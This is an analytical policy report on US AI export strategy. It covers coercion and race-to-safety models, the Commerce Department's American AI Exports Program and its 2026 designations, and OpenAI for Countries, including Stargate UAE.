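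Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, put this argument into a formal model. A dominant country's power over a buyer is the difference between how well the buyer does with access and how well it would do without it. This power rises steeply as the dominant supplier approaches complete control. In the standard form of such models, losing a supplier multiplies the cost of an input by

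(1 − *w*)^(−1/(*σ* − 1)),

where *w* is the supplier's share of the buyer's spending on that input and *σ* measures how easily the buyer can substitute something else.

Suppose, for illustration, that *σ* is 3. Losing a supplier with a 95% share then makes the input about 4.5 times as expensive. At an 85% share the factor is 2.6, so a country can protect itself considerably by moving a tenth of its purchases to other suppliers. At Sacks's 80% it is 2.2. If substitutes are much better, with *σ* at 11, losing even the 95% supplier raises the cost by only about a third.

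Chips are probably closer to the first case and models to the second. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The article calls seeking such alternatives the rational response to an American cut-off. The precedent for controlling software is also discouraging. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition, then largely gave up by 2000 because anyone could copy the code.

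Hedging poses a similar problem for the coalition-lead logic, because a country with a good substitute for American AI has less reason to give its support in exchange for it.

In the model of Clayton and colleagues, the dominant country can gain by credibly limiting its own use of threats, because buyers then have less reason to build alternatives and it keeps more of its power. Trump used part of this reasoning when he signed the export order, saying that Biden's restrictions had driven "even our friends into the arms of China", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers*. The same reasoning applies to his own administration's cut-offs, but under his order partner countries can rely only on Washington's goodwill for continued access.

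### What exports cost at home

In all three arguments, a sale abroad is a gain, but when chips are scarce it also leaves fewer for American labs to install at home. Supply is hard to expand quickly. Akimitsu finds that a single firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need.

A lab short of chips can do little about it quickly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats a lab's compute as split among serving customers, developing stronger models and safety research, so more for one use means less for the others. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) adds that one frontier lab buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before it needs the machines.

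Market share and the lead can move in opposite directions, as an example with invented figures shows. American firms supply 100 units of chips a year and Chinese firms supply 20. At first, the American firms export 20 units to third countries and the Chinese firms export 10. Each country's labs use the chips that aren't exported.

| Case (all figures invented) | US output | US exports | Kept in US | Kept in China | US share of third-country market | Home compute, US to China |
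|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest exports | 100 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 67% | 8 to 1 |
| Export push | 100 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 80% | 6 to 1 |
| Export push that displaces Chinese chips | 100 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 100% | 3 to 1 |
| Export push that pays for new capacity | 130 | 40 | 90 | 10 | 80% | 9 to 1 |

Doubling exports raises the American share of the foreign market to the 80% that Sacks would call winning, but reduces the American advantage in home compute from 8:1 to 6:1. The loss of capability would be proportionally smaller. Gan assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of compute. If both countries' labs have equally good models and spend the same share of compute on research, the American advantage in speed would then fall from about 2.8 times to 2.4 times.

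In the third case, the United States wins every foreign customer but has the smallest lead of the three, because the Chinese chips that third countries stop buying go to Chinese labs instead. This could well happen while China is short of chips. The America First Policy Institute itself notes that China's output is so small that exports "trade sharply against domestic use", but it does not conclude that taking Huawei's customers could help Chinese labs. Once Huawei has chips to spare, losing customers would reduce its revenue and scale without giving those labs chips they needed.

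The most important assumption is that American output is fixed. If the extra 20 units of exports lead manufacturers to produce more than 20 extra units, American labs end up with more chips than before, as in the last row. This is the strongest form of the scale argument. But factories take years to build, so the lead would shrink before it grew, and a temporary dip could be damaging if the next few years are decisive.

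The result also changes if something other than chips limits American labs. Suppose American data centers have enough electricity for only 60 units. The 20 units that the export push sends abroad would have sat idle at home, so selling them would not shrink the lead. Since power limits new data centers in the United States, this may be the best short-term argument for exports.

Whether exports secure a lead also depends on who uses the chips and whether the lead is meant to be America's alone or a coalition's. An American lab can rent compute in a foreign data center, so a chip in Norway may still train an American model. A chip in Japan adds to a coalition's lead if Japan is a member and someone there uses the chip for frontier research. Exports to allies therefore fit the goal of a coalition lead much better than that of a lead for the United States alone. Most buyers, however, will probably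 use their chips to run existing models.

### How a lead could buy safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal treatment of Amodei's idea that a lead can allow time for safety, is much older than his essays. It models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

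A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows the teams' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader finish is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore holds back as long as

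*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

The formula supports Amodei's claim that a bigger lead leaves more room for caution, but it gives enmity equal weight. If export controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also make the rival more afraid of losing, raising enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, the safety level stays at 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects and common aims. Talk of dominance probably increases it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds little public sign that China is trying to beat the United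 States to superintelligence, but warns that the narrative of a race could push China into one.

The argument also depends on the leader believing that the danger is serious. In the model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because it counts a disaster as a total loss. Sacks wrote in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios reported, and a government that agrees with him has little reason to slow down.

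The leader also has to act as a single team, because Δ is the distance to the next team, wherever it is based. If several American labs are level, a long national lead over China gives none of them room for caution unless the government or an agreement makes them slow down together.

Gan estimates how much that could matter, using a scenario in which three labs race through the final stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three follow the same rule limiting how much compute each puts into research, the final stage takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Neither figure is a forecast, because Gan takes the 75% as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The comparison still suggests that domestic coordination could make AI development much safer. Gan also finds that the White House accord of September 2026 would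 not slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

Keeping more chips at home does not solve this problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner in expectation, but can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. So the compute that American labs lose to exports might otherwise have sped up the race.

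Finally, the rival may not hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which two states each choose between racing and pausing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and each fears losing more than catastrophe, both race. When the gap is wide, the leader may pause, but the other state may then race because it sees a chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment, where human players who fell behind tended to turn to unsafe development. That finding is tentative because it came from exploratory analysis after both of the study's pre-registered hypotheses had failed.

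### Which goals conflict

The doctrine conflicts with itself in two ways, whatever the figures turn out to be. The US government cannot expect buyers to build on American technology as if access were secure while it keeps threatening to withdraw that access. And if American labs are left free to race one another, the government cannot count the national lead as time to work on safety.

How much exports conflict with the lead, by contrast, depends on empirical factors such as how many extra chips each foreign sale eventually brings into production, whether American labs are short of chips or of power, and how much exported compute Chinese companies end up using. Market share alone cannot settle the question. In the invented example, an 80% share went with a 6 to 1 advantage in one case and 9 to 1 in another.

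## The AI exports program: rules, applications and first selections

Executive Order 14320 left the Commerce Department to write the rules of the AI exports program, which the department launched on October 21, 2025, the order's deadline. *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Mintz, describes the program as part of a strategy to build a coalition of allies. The rules mostly resemble ordinary export promotion. Companies put together packages of AI products, Commerce approves those it considers in the national interest, and American officials offer them to foreign buyers.

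The U.S. Department of Commerce first asked companies and researchers how the program should work, and several think tanks replied in December. The department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (March 2026) introduced two kinds of consortium. A pre-set consortium is a standing team that can supply foreign buyers with a complete stack, and American officials present its package abroad as part of a "menu". An on-demand consortium forms for a particular deal and supplies only the layers that deal needs.

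The call for pre-set packages ran from April 1 to June 30, 2026. On June 12, while companies were finishing their proposals to sell American AI abroad, Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. According to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, concluded that the strategy behind the program no longer mattered to decision makers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy thought the program was still worth joining, but said companies would have to plan for suddenly losing a layer of their package. Commerce still received 78 applications, but many applicants had probably done most of the work before June 12.

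### What a package contains

The main rulebook is the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a notice from the part of Commerce that promotes American exports. It requires products or services in each of five layers:

1. Hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
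2. Data pipelines and labeling systems, which prepare the data that models use
3. AI models and systems
4. Security for those models and systems
5. Applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, farming or government administration

A buyer does not have to take all five layers, and Commerce promises to interpret them broadly. Because cloud services count toward the first layer, a company can meet the hardware requirement by renting out computing power, without selling any chips.

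One example is the package from Salesforce, a business software company, which runs on the company's own cloud system (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Its subsidiary Informatica manages the data, and AI agents use a mix of Salesforce's models and other companies' models. A foreign ministry that bought this package would get something closer to a software subscription than to a data center.

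A consortium needs no particular legal form and can have a single member. The largest supplier by value in each layer must join, but smaller suppliers can stay outside. One company, the "anchor member", submits the proposal and deals with Commerce on behalf of the others. It must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States and experience of selling abroad. The American subsidiary of a foreign group does not qualify.

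### How American a package has to be

Commerce presumes the hardware is American enough if US content makes up at least 51% of its value. It defines US content as the percentage of value that comes from manufacturing in the United States, including the cost of US inputs, US assembly and US services "associated with the manufacturing". The notice does not specify whether designing a chip is such a service. This matters because the most valuable item in a package is often an AI chip that an American company designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan.

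Suppose a consortium offers hardware worth $1 billion, of which $600 million is for chips. The chip designer pays $150 million to have them made in Taiwan with Korean memory. The other $450 million covers its design work, software and profit. The table gives the US content on a narrow reading, which excludes that $450 million, and a broad reading, which includes it.

| Item (all figures invented, in $ millions) | Price | US content, narrow reading | US content, broad reading |
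|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips designed in the US and made in Taiwan | 600 | 0 | 450 |
| Servers assembled in the US, mostly from imported parts | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Networking and storage | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Cooling and power equipment made in the US | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 (22%) | 670 (67%) |

The same package falls 29 percentage points short of the 51% threshold on the narrow reading and clears it easily on the other. It would just reach the threshold if Commerce accepted $290 million of the disputed $450 million. The narrow reading seems closer to the wording, since a designer's profit is not really a manufacturing cost. But it would leave most packages built around Taiwanese-made chips below the threshold, which Commerce presumably did not intend.

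The ambiguity may not matter much in practice, because the 51% threshold is not a strict requirement. A consortium has to make "reasonable efforts" to meet it, and Commerce may ask for changes if a package falls short, but the shortfall does not automatically disqualify the package. Meeting the threshold also does not guarantee approval.

The rules for models are stricter and concern ownership. Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that holds the rights to the model, and no country of concern, nor any company or citizen of one, may own or control it. Commerce makes an exception for open-weight models from other foreign countries if an American company deploys, fine-tunes, secures and supports them. A French open-weight model could therefore be part of a package.

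The program excludes Chinese open-weight models, however popular they are with buyers. Commerce does not explain how it would treat a model that someone else has built on Chinese weights, such as the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think. This could become awkward, since some of the governments Washington wants as customers are proud of such models.

More generally, a consortium may not include a member, subcontractor or local partner that is based in a country of concern or majority-owned by one. But in the hardware layer, consortia must disclose any products from such companies, which suggests that a Chinese manufacturer could still sell components for a package if it had no other role and the consortium disclosed them.

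Companies from friendly countries can join a consortium and supply the data, security or application layers without special permission. They need an exception to provide a closed model or the largest share of the hardware. Commerce can grant one "in exceptional cases" to what it calls a National Champion Enterprise, if it finds that the company's role serves the US national interest. The exception covers only packages for the company's home country. A Korean chipmaker with an exception could provide the largest share of the hardware for a package aimed at South Korea, but not for one aimed at Vietnam.

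This exception should appeal to countries that want sovereign AI, because they can keep a national company at the center of the system. But it also limits how far allies can take part as producers. Under Commerce's rules, an American company always leads the consortium, and the foreign champion is limited to its home market. If several democracies were building a stack together, a Korean or Dutch company would probably lead some of the exports to third countries.

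### Target markets and the value of a designation

Each consortium has to name at least one target market, identify the foreign competition there, and explain how its offer would serve US interests. It does not need a buyer, but Commerce considers the case stronger if demand already exists and if the US government could influence a customer who is choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. Officials may still designate a package for any market.

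Reviewers consider whether a proposal follows the program's rules, whether it advances the goals of the executive order, how it handles national security risks such as diversion to the wrong user, and how good its cybersecurity is. Commerce does not use a scoring formula and has not capped the number of packages. It promises to designate every proposal it finds to be in the national interest, so applicants are not competing for places.

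A designated package receives one or more of four benefits:

- Introductions to foreign governments and support from American officials in pursuing deals
- A chance to appear at the program's events
- Priority review of applications for export licences
- Priority referral to federal agencies that provide financing

Commerce states that designation does not guarantee a licence, a loan, any specific kind of advocacy, or a customer. The department may also support a rival consortium or a company outside the program. Two designated consortia could bid for the same contract.

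A faster licence review helps only where a licence is required. That became true of some important markets on November 19, 2026, three days after the first designations. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if those companies meet reporting requirements. American cloud companies can therefore keep building data centers in these countries, but a local buyer that wants its own chips now has a reason to look for a designated seller.

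### 78 applications and 33 designations

On July 6, 2026, the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications. Commerce designated the first 33 packages on November 16. *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS, counts 19 companies as anchor members, several of which lead more than one consortium. The 19 include Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. Stan reports that Salesforce also leads a consortium.

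These selections came later than Commerce had planned. Its notice set a target of 14 business days to check that an application was complete and another 60 calendar days to make a decision, so a company that applied on the last day could expect an answer by about September 19.

| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the program | October 21, 2025 | October 21, 2025 |
| Call for pre-set packages | October 21, 2025 | April 1, 2026 |
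| Deadline for applications | 90 days after the call | June 30, 2026 |
| First designations | About September 19, 2026, at the latest | November 16, 2026 |
| Start of on-demand applications | No date in the April notice | November 30, 2026 |

The planned date for the call comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that had already complained that the program was months behind. The delays in the call and the decisions total about seven months. The delay in decisions is harder to measure for any single company, because the 60 days began only once Commerce considered an application complete, and Commerce called its timetable an intention. But it had also promised to decide on a rolling basis, so a company that applied in early April could have hoped for an answer in June.

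Commerce has accepted 33 of 78 proposed packages, so the acceptance rate for the first round will be at least 42%. It could be higher, because Stan describes the 33 as a first group and the other 45 may still be under review. Companies whose packages are rejected may also revise their proposals and try again. The rate is for packages rather than companies, since one company can take part in several.

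The on-demand round may prove more important, because its applicants bring a specific overseas deal. They don't need to offer the full stack, which was the program's original selling point.

### Where the money would come from

The executive order directs existing agencies to support designated packages with the tools they already have, and sets aside no new money. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a federal bank, lends to foreign buyers of American goods and insures or guarantees private loans to them. The International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) has a larger lending capacity and can also invest in projects and insure them against political risks. The US Trade and Development Agency pays for technical assistance and feasibility studies.

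EXIM prepared its own scheme for AI exports in spring 2026, which it has since renamed the ExportSI Initiative. According to a summary quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026), the scheme would offer insurance and loan guarantees for medium-term deals, and direct loans and guarantees for long-term ones. EXIM now accepts a simple statement from the exporter instead of a detailed certificate of the content's origin, and it will finance more foreign content than usual. It estimates that this adds more than $80 million in support, or about a third, apparently for a sample deal. The change should help sellers of chips made in Taiwan, though it does little for American manufacturing.

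By law, the bank can have $135 billion outstanding, and it was using about $34 billion of that, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. It had not disclosed how much of the rest would go to AI, at what interest rates, or to which customers. IFP says the bank's leaders have signaled plans to put as much as all of the remaining capacity into energy and critical minerals.

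EXIM's actual lending is much smaller. EXIM (2026) reports authorizing $5.1 billion in medium- and long-term export credit across all industries in 2025. At that pace, it would need about 20 years to use up $100 billion, although it says 2026 has already been a record year.

IFP estimates that EXIM and DFC together have about $305 billion to commit over six years, or about $51 billion a year across every sector they support. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Federal loans are therefore unlikely to change the plans of a company like Microsoft. They could matter more for a buyer in a poorer country, where borrowing is expensive and private lenders worry about war, currency collapse or expropriation.

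### Would the deals have happened anyway?

Evaluators call the difference a public program makes its "additionality." If ten deals worth $1 billion each go through with government support, and eight would have gone through without it, the program has added $2 billion in exports, even though officials can cite $10 billion.

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the program, on its current course, will end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. It argues that Commerce has handed the main strategic decisions to industry while telling companies almost nothing about which markets matter or what foreign governments want. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, doubts that companies need the help, since their usual sales channels abroad seem to work well. It warns that companies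 could free-ride on the government's efforts, or that the government could take credit for their sales. Consensus Drift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* adds that officials and well-connected companies could steer the program toward their own favorite deals.

There is some evidence for this criticism. According to IFP, American companies already accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centers outside the United States in 2025. Salesforce says it supports government work in more than 30 countries. Companies like these do not need trade officials to introduce them to most foreign governments.

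China also has few AI chips to sell abroad. IFP cites estimates that it made between 200,000 and 805,000 of them in 2025, while American companies probably supplied about 11 million. IFP also mentions a ready-made AI system that Huawei and iFlytek advertise as having almost 70 foreign destinations. Selling one to each of 70 countries would take only 1,120 chips. For now, American officials can't have many large hardware deals to win back from Chinese rivals. Competition from Chinese models is much stronger, but loan guarantees do little to counter models that anyone can download for free.

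Defenders reply that government support changes more than the price. Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, argues that it encourages hesitant importers, helps them understand what AI can do for them, and produces deals that would not otherwise happen. He thinks timing is crucial because the United States should reach these countries before Chinese exporters do. This argument has some merit, since a deal that officials bring forward by two years is partly additional even if it would have happened eventually. But getting there first is less urgent if China exports little, so the argument depends on how quickly Huawei and others can increase production.

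The rules also partly address the critics' objections, since Commerce prefers, but does not require, markets where American involvement could sway the buyer. Before the notice came out, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had similarly recommended that Commerce concentrate scarce resources on "swing markets" where companies invest too little.

Winter-Levy and Tawil admit that a stricter rule would have its own problems. Deals that need public support are the most likely to fail commercially, and governments are most eager to hedge between the United States and China in the markets where Chinese competition is real. IFP gives the example of a one-gigawatt data center in Kenya, which Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced in May 2024 with backing from the American and Kenyan governments. More than a year later, construction had reportedly not begun, partly because there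 were too few customers.

Winter-Levy and Tawil want officials to ask whether a deal has a serious client in a contested country, and whether that client would find it hard to switch suppliers later. They think the government should, in rare cases, start the process itself. Commerce and the Trade and Development Agency would turn a foreign partner's needs into a description that American companies could bid on. The partner would choose the winner, and federal agencies would help finance the deal.

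On-demand applications could make this kind of scrutiny easier, because officials can ask why an actual transaction needs their help. The same round will also attract companies whose deals are nearly done. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* broadly favors the program but concedes that federal support can improve an offer, not replace companies' own work in a market.

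Commerce has an incentive not to ask too many questions about whether deals needed its help. In October 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) publicized the deals companies had won with official advocacy since Trump took office, and compared the total with $73.4 billion over the same period under Biden. Neither total is evidence of how many deals depended on the advocacy. If Commerce counts AI exports in the same way, the program will look successful almost regardless of what it does.

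### Guardrails and better measurements

To remedy this, IFP proposed in its December 2025 reply to Commerce that the government track how long each data center takes to open, how much of its capacity customers use, how much of the planned capacity the companies deliver, and whether the center can make a profit without further public support. Officials would also record how many cloud customers renew their contracts, which is a more direct test of lock-in than the signing of a deal.

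To measure additionality, IFP suggests crediting the program with a share of each project's computing power equal to the government's share of the financing. A program that put $1 into a $10 billion data center would get almost no credit for it. This method is simple, but it can understate the effect of a small insurance policy that persuades other investors to take part, and overstate the effect of a large federal loan that only replaces a private one. IFP recognizes the problem and recommends borrowing methods from development banks, which also consider whether they changed a project's timing or attracted other investors.

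Its second set of proposals concerns security. For exports that give foreign countries direct access to large amounts of advanced computing power, IFP wants consortia to:

- submit plans for physical security and cybersecurity
- certify that nobody will use the equipment for military, surveillance or other purposes contrary to US security interests
- keep the hardware at an approved location, and report any sale or suspected diversion
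- keep records and let Commerce inspect the site

It suggests tougher conditions for smuggling hotspots and for countries with a record of using technology for surveillance and other abuses. For example, chips could confirm their location electronically, and the partner government might have to act against smuggling before it received a package.

IFP had also asked Commerce to count American-run cloud services as exports and to let large companies apply alone. The April notice allows both, though Commerce may have arrived at these ideas independently. On security, however, Commerce asks consortia to describe their own precautions and follow existing law. The only common minimum is an expectation that their cybersecurity be in line with American or comparable standards. The notice includes no measures of success.

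Winter-Levy and Tawil also favor guardrails, including customer checks and measures against smuggling. Their views on these matters are not independent of IFP's, since IFP's section on metrics comes from a longer memo they wrote, and Tawil helped IFP with the research.

### What the rules contain of the five tests

The April notice does more to meet the lead test than the other tests, but still fairly little. Commerce keeps Chinese companies out of the packages, requires compliance with export controls, and prefers proposals that could win customers from Chinese suppliers. These provisions protect the American stack and its market share. But exports could reduce the lead mainly by taking chips that American labs need, and none of the four considerations for approval covers whether those labs are short of the chips a consortium wants to sell abroad.

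The notice's membership rules are more detailed for sellers than for buyers. They cover where a seller has its headquarters, who owns it and what share of its hardware comes from American factories. A buyer only has to pass the usual checks on end users and export controls. The four considerations do not include the buyer's political system, elections, civil liberties or use of AI for surveillance. Officials could consider these matters under "national interest" but are not required to.

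A package has to cover the full stack, which is relevant to sharing, but Commerce does not require the newest chips or the best models, so a consortium could qualify with an older generation. Under the notice, the buyer pays for the package but does not have to give anything else in exchange, such as support for American export controls, let alone for a strategy to promote democracy. IFP's proposal to require action against smuggling would satisfy the looser version of the exchange test, and addressing its concern with surveillance would add at least one political standard for membership.

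The notice does not address how the United States should use its lead. Its security requirements are meant to protect the exported systems and keep the chips from the wrong users, but they do not give researchers more time to work on safety.

### From a menu to a sale

After Commerce designates a package, the consortium still has to find a buyer, sign a contract, arrange financing and, in some countries, obtain a licence. Then someone has to build or install the system and persuade people to use it. IANS points out that selection brings government support but is not an export contract. No sale of a designated package seems to have been announced by early December 2026, though the selections were then less than three weeks old.

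Program records will therefore overstate exports if some of the 33 packages never find a customer. They can also omit much of what is exported, because companies and governments remain free to make deals outside the program. On November 23, a week after the designations, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) disclosed an agreement to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Commerce negotiated it directly with Qatar's government, and the announcement does not mention the exports program.

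## OpenAI for Countries and similar company offers

American AI companies also make their own offers to foreign governments. The best known is OpenAI for Countries, which OpenAI (2025) announced on May 7, 2025, eleven weeks before the White House published its Action Plan. The program is part of Stargate, the data center venture that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had presented with President Trump that January. OpenAI said many governments had since asked for their own Stargates.

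### From an op-ed to an offer

Much of the program's political language goes back to "Who Will Control the Future of AI?", an op-ed by Sam Altman that the Washington Post published in July 2024, about three months before Amodei's essay on the entente. Altman saw only two options, a world in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power. He called for an American-led coalition of like-minded countries, better security around AI, more data centers and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms for developing AI safely.

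That is close to the argument for a coalition lead, and OpenAI kept the same language when it turned the idea into a product. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) contrasts AI shaped by democratic principles with the "autocratic version" that China is advancing. In Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said the world would have to choose between the two. Altman was due to testify the next day at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI race".

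Altman's op-ed was about like-minded countries, but OpenAI opened the program to "interested" ones. OpenAI defines democratic AI as AI that protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles. It gives three examples: people should be free to decide how they use AI, governments should not use it "to amass control", and companies should compete in a free market. These standards apply to the technology and its use, so a government could in principle meet them without holding elections, though that would be unusual.

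OpenAI said it would help a partner country build data centers on its own territory, so that sensitive data could stay there. It would also give citizens a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture. OpenAI promised to keep improving the security of its models and of the buildings that house them. The company and the partner country would both put money into a national start-up fund.

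In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate and therefore, in OpenAI's words, in "continued US-led AI leadership". The exports program does not require buyers to make a similar investment. A government that helps pay for data centers in Texas adds to the American lead more directly than one that buys American chips. But it presumably expects a return on its investment, and investing does not involve supporting democracy or chip controls.

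OpenAI also promised to coordinate the program with the US government, and it keeps control of its models. Under its security policy for the program, OpenAI approves everyone who has access to the models and reviews each model before deploying it abroad. A partner can therefore host a data center and still depend on an American company for the models that run there. This is a limited form of sovereign AI, but few countries have the resources for the full form. Schwartz (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* that AI demands almost endless computing power and engineering talent.

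### The partner countries

OpenAI initially aimed for ten projects with countries or regions. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) reports 11 partner countries with a combined population of more than 350 million. By then the former British finance minister George Osborne was running the program, and OpenAI was adding offers in education, health, job training, cybersecurity and disaster relief. These offers need far less capital than data centers.

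The table covers those 11 countries plus Malta and Chile, which *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) lists as later partners. The status for Argentina, Australia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy and South Korea is what OpenAI gave in January 2026. The last column gives each country's rating in *Freedom in the World 2025*, an index of political rights and civil liberties by the American nonprofit Freedom House. GPUs are the type of chip that most AI runs on.

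| Country | Date | What the parties agreed | Planned size | Owner or operator | Status | Freedom House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Feb. 2025 | ChatGPT Edu in secondary schools | No data center | OpenAI runs the service | Running | Free |
| United Arab Emirates | May 2025 | Stargate UAE; ChatGPT nationwide | 1 GW, with 200 MW due in 2026 | G42 builds; OpenAI and Oracle operate | First 200 MW built, not yet running | Not Free |
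| Norway | July 2025 | Stargate Norway | 230 MW; 100,000 GPUs | Nscale, at first jointly with Aker | Dropped as a direct OpenAI project; Microsoft rents capacity | Free |
| United Kingdom | July and Sept. 2025 | Memorandum, then Stargate UK | Up to 8,000 GPUs, later 31,000 | Nscale | Paused | Free |
| Greece | Sept. 2025 | AI in schools; help for start-ups | No data center | OpenAI runs the service | Running as a pilot | Free |
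| Germany | Sept. 2025 | AI tools for government agencies | 4,000 GPUs | SAP, through its subsidiary Delos | Announced | Free |
| South Korea | Oct. 2025 | Stargate Korea; joint research | No figure given | Samsung and SK are partners | Announced | Free |
| Argentina | Oct. 2025 | Data center; help with public services | Up to 500 MW | Sur Energy leads | Announced | Free |
| Australia | Dec. 2025 | Data center in Sydney; job training | A$7 billion campus | NEXTDC | Announced | Free |
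| Ireland | By Jan. 2026 | Training for small firms and founders | No data center | OpenAI with Irish partners | Announced | Free |
| Italy | By Jan. 2026 | Help for start-ups | No data center | OpenAI with a state-backed fund | Announced | Free |
| Malta | May 2026 | Free ChatGPT Plus for citizens | No data center | OpenAI runs the service | Announced | Free |
| Chile | Nov. 2026 | Training for officials; help for start-ups | No data center | OpenAI and the science ministry | Announced, non-binding | Free |

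Twelve of the 13 countries are rated Free, a better result by number of countries than that of the government's exports program. OpenAI's result is much worse when measured by hardware, because the one country rated Not Free has by far the largest planned site and the only one known to have completed its first phase.

OpenAI also runs a separate education program, whose first partners include four governments that are not in the table: Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. Freedom House rates Kazakhstan Not Free and Jordan Partly Free, so OpenAI does not require its partners to have a good democracy rating.

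### Stargate UAE

OpenAI announced its first partnership under the program, with the UAE, in May 2025, a week after President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1-gigawatt cluster, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, within a larger planned campus. The first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026. OpenAI said the site could provide computing power within a 2,000-mile radius, which holds up to half the world's population, so the UAE would be a regional hub as well as a customer.

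The Emirati company G42 builds the Stargate UAE site, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), on the official website of the UAE's president. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* adds that G42 pays for the buildings, and that in May 2025 the partners had not finalized anything beyond the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of the announced capacity.

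The UAE promised to invest in Stargate's American sites in return. OpenAI gave no amount, but linked the promise to the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, writes that funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they do, OpenAI will depend on the Gulf for capital while the UAE depends on OpenAI for models, and the company will find it harder to set conditions.

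The location has turned out to be dangerous. In March 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces and damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. A month later, its armed forces released a video naming Stargate as a target, with a map showing the site beside an air base that American aircraft use. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that planners were replacing the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some underground. Reuters relied on six unnamed sources and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost.

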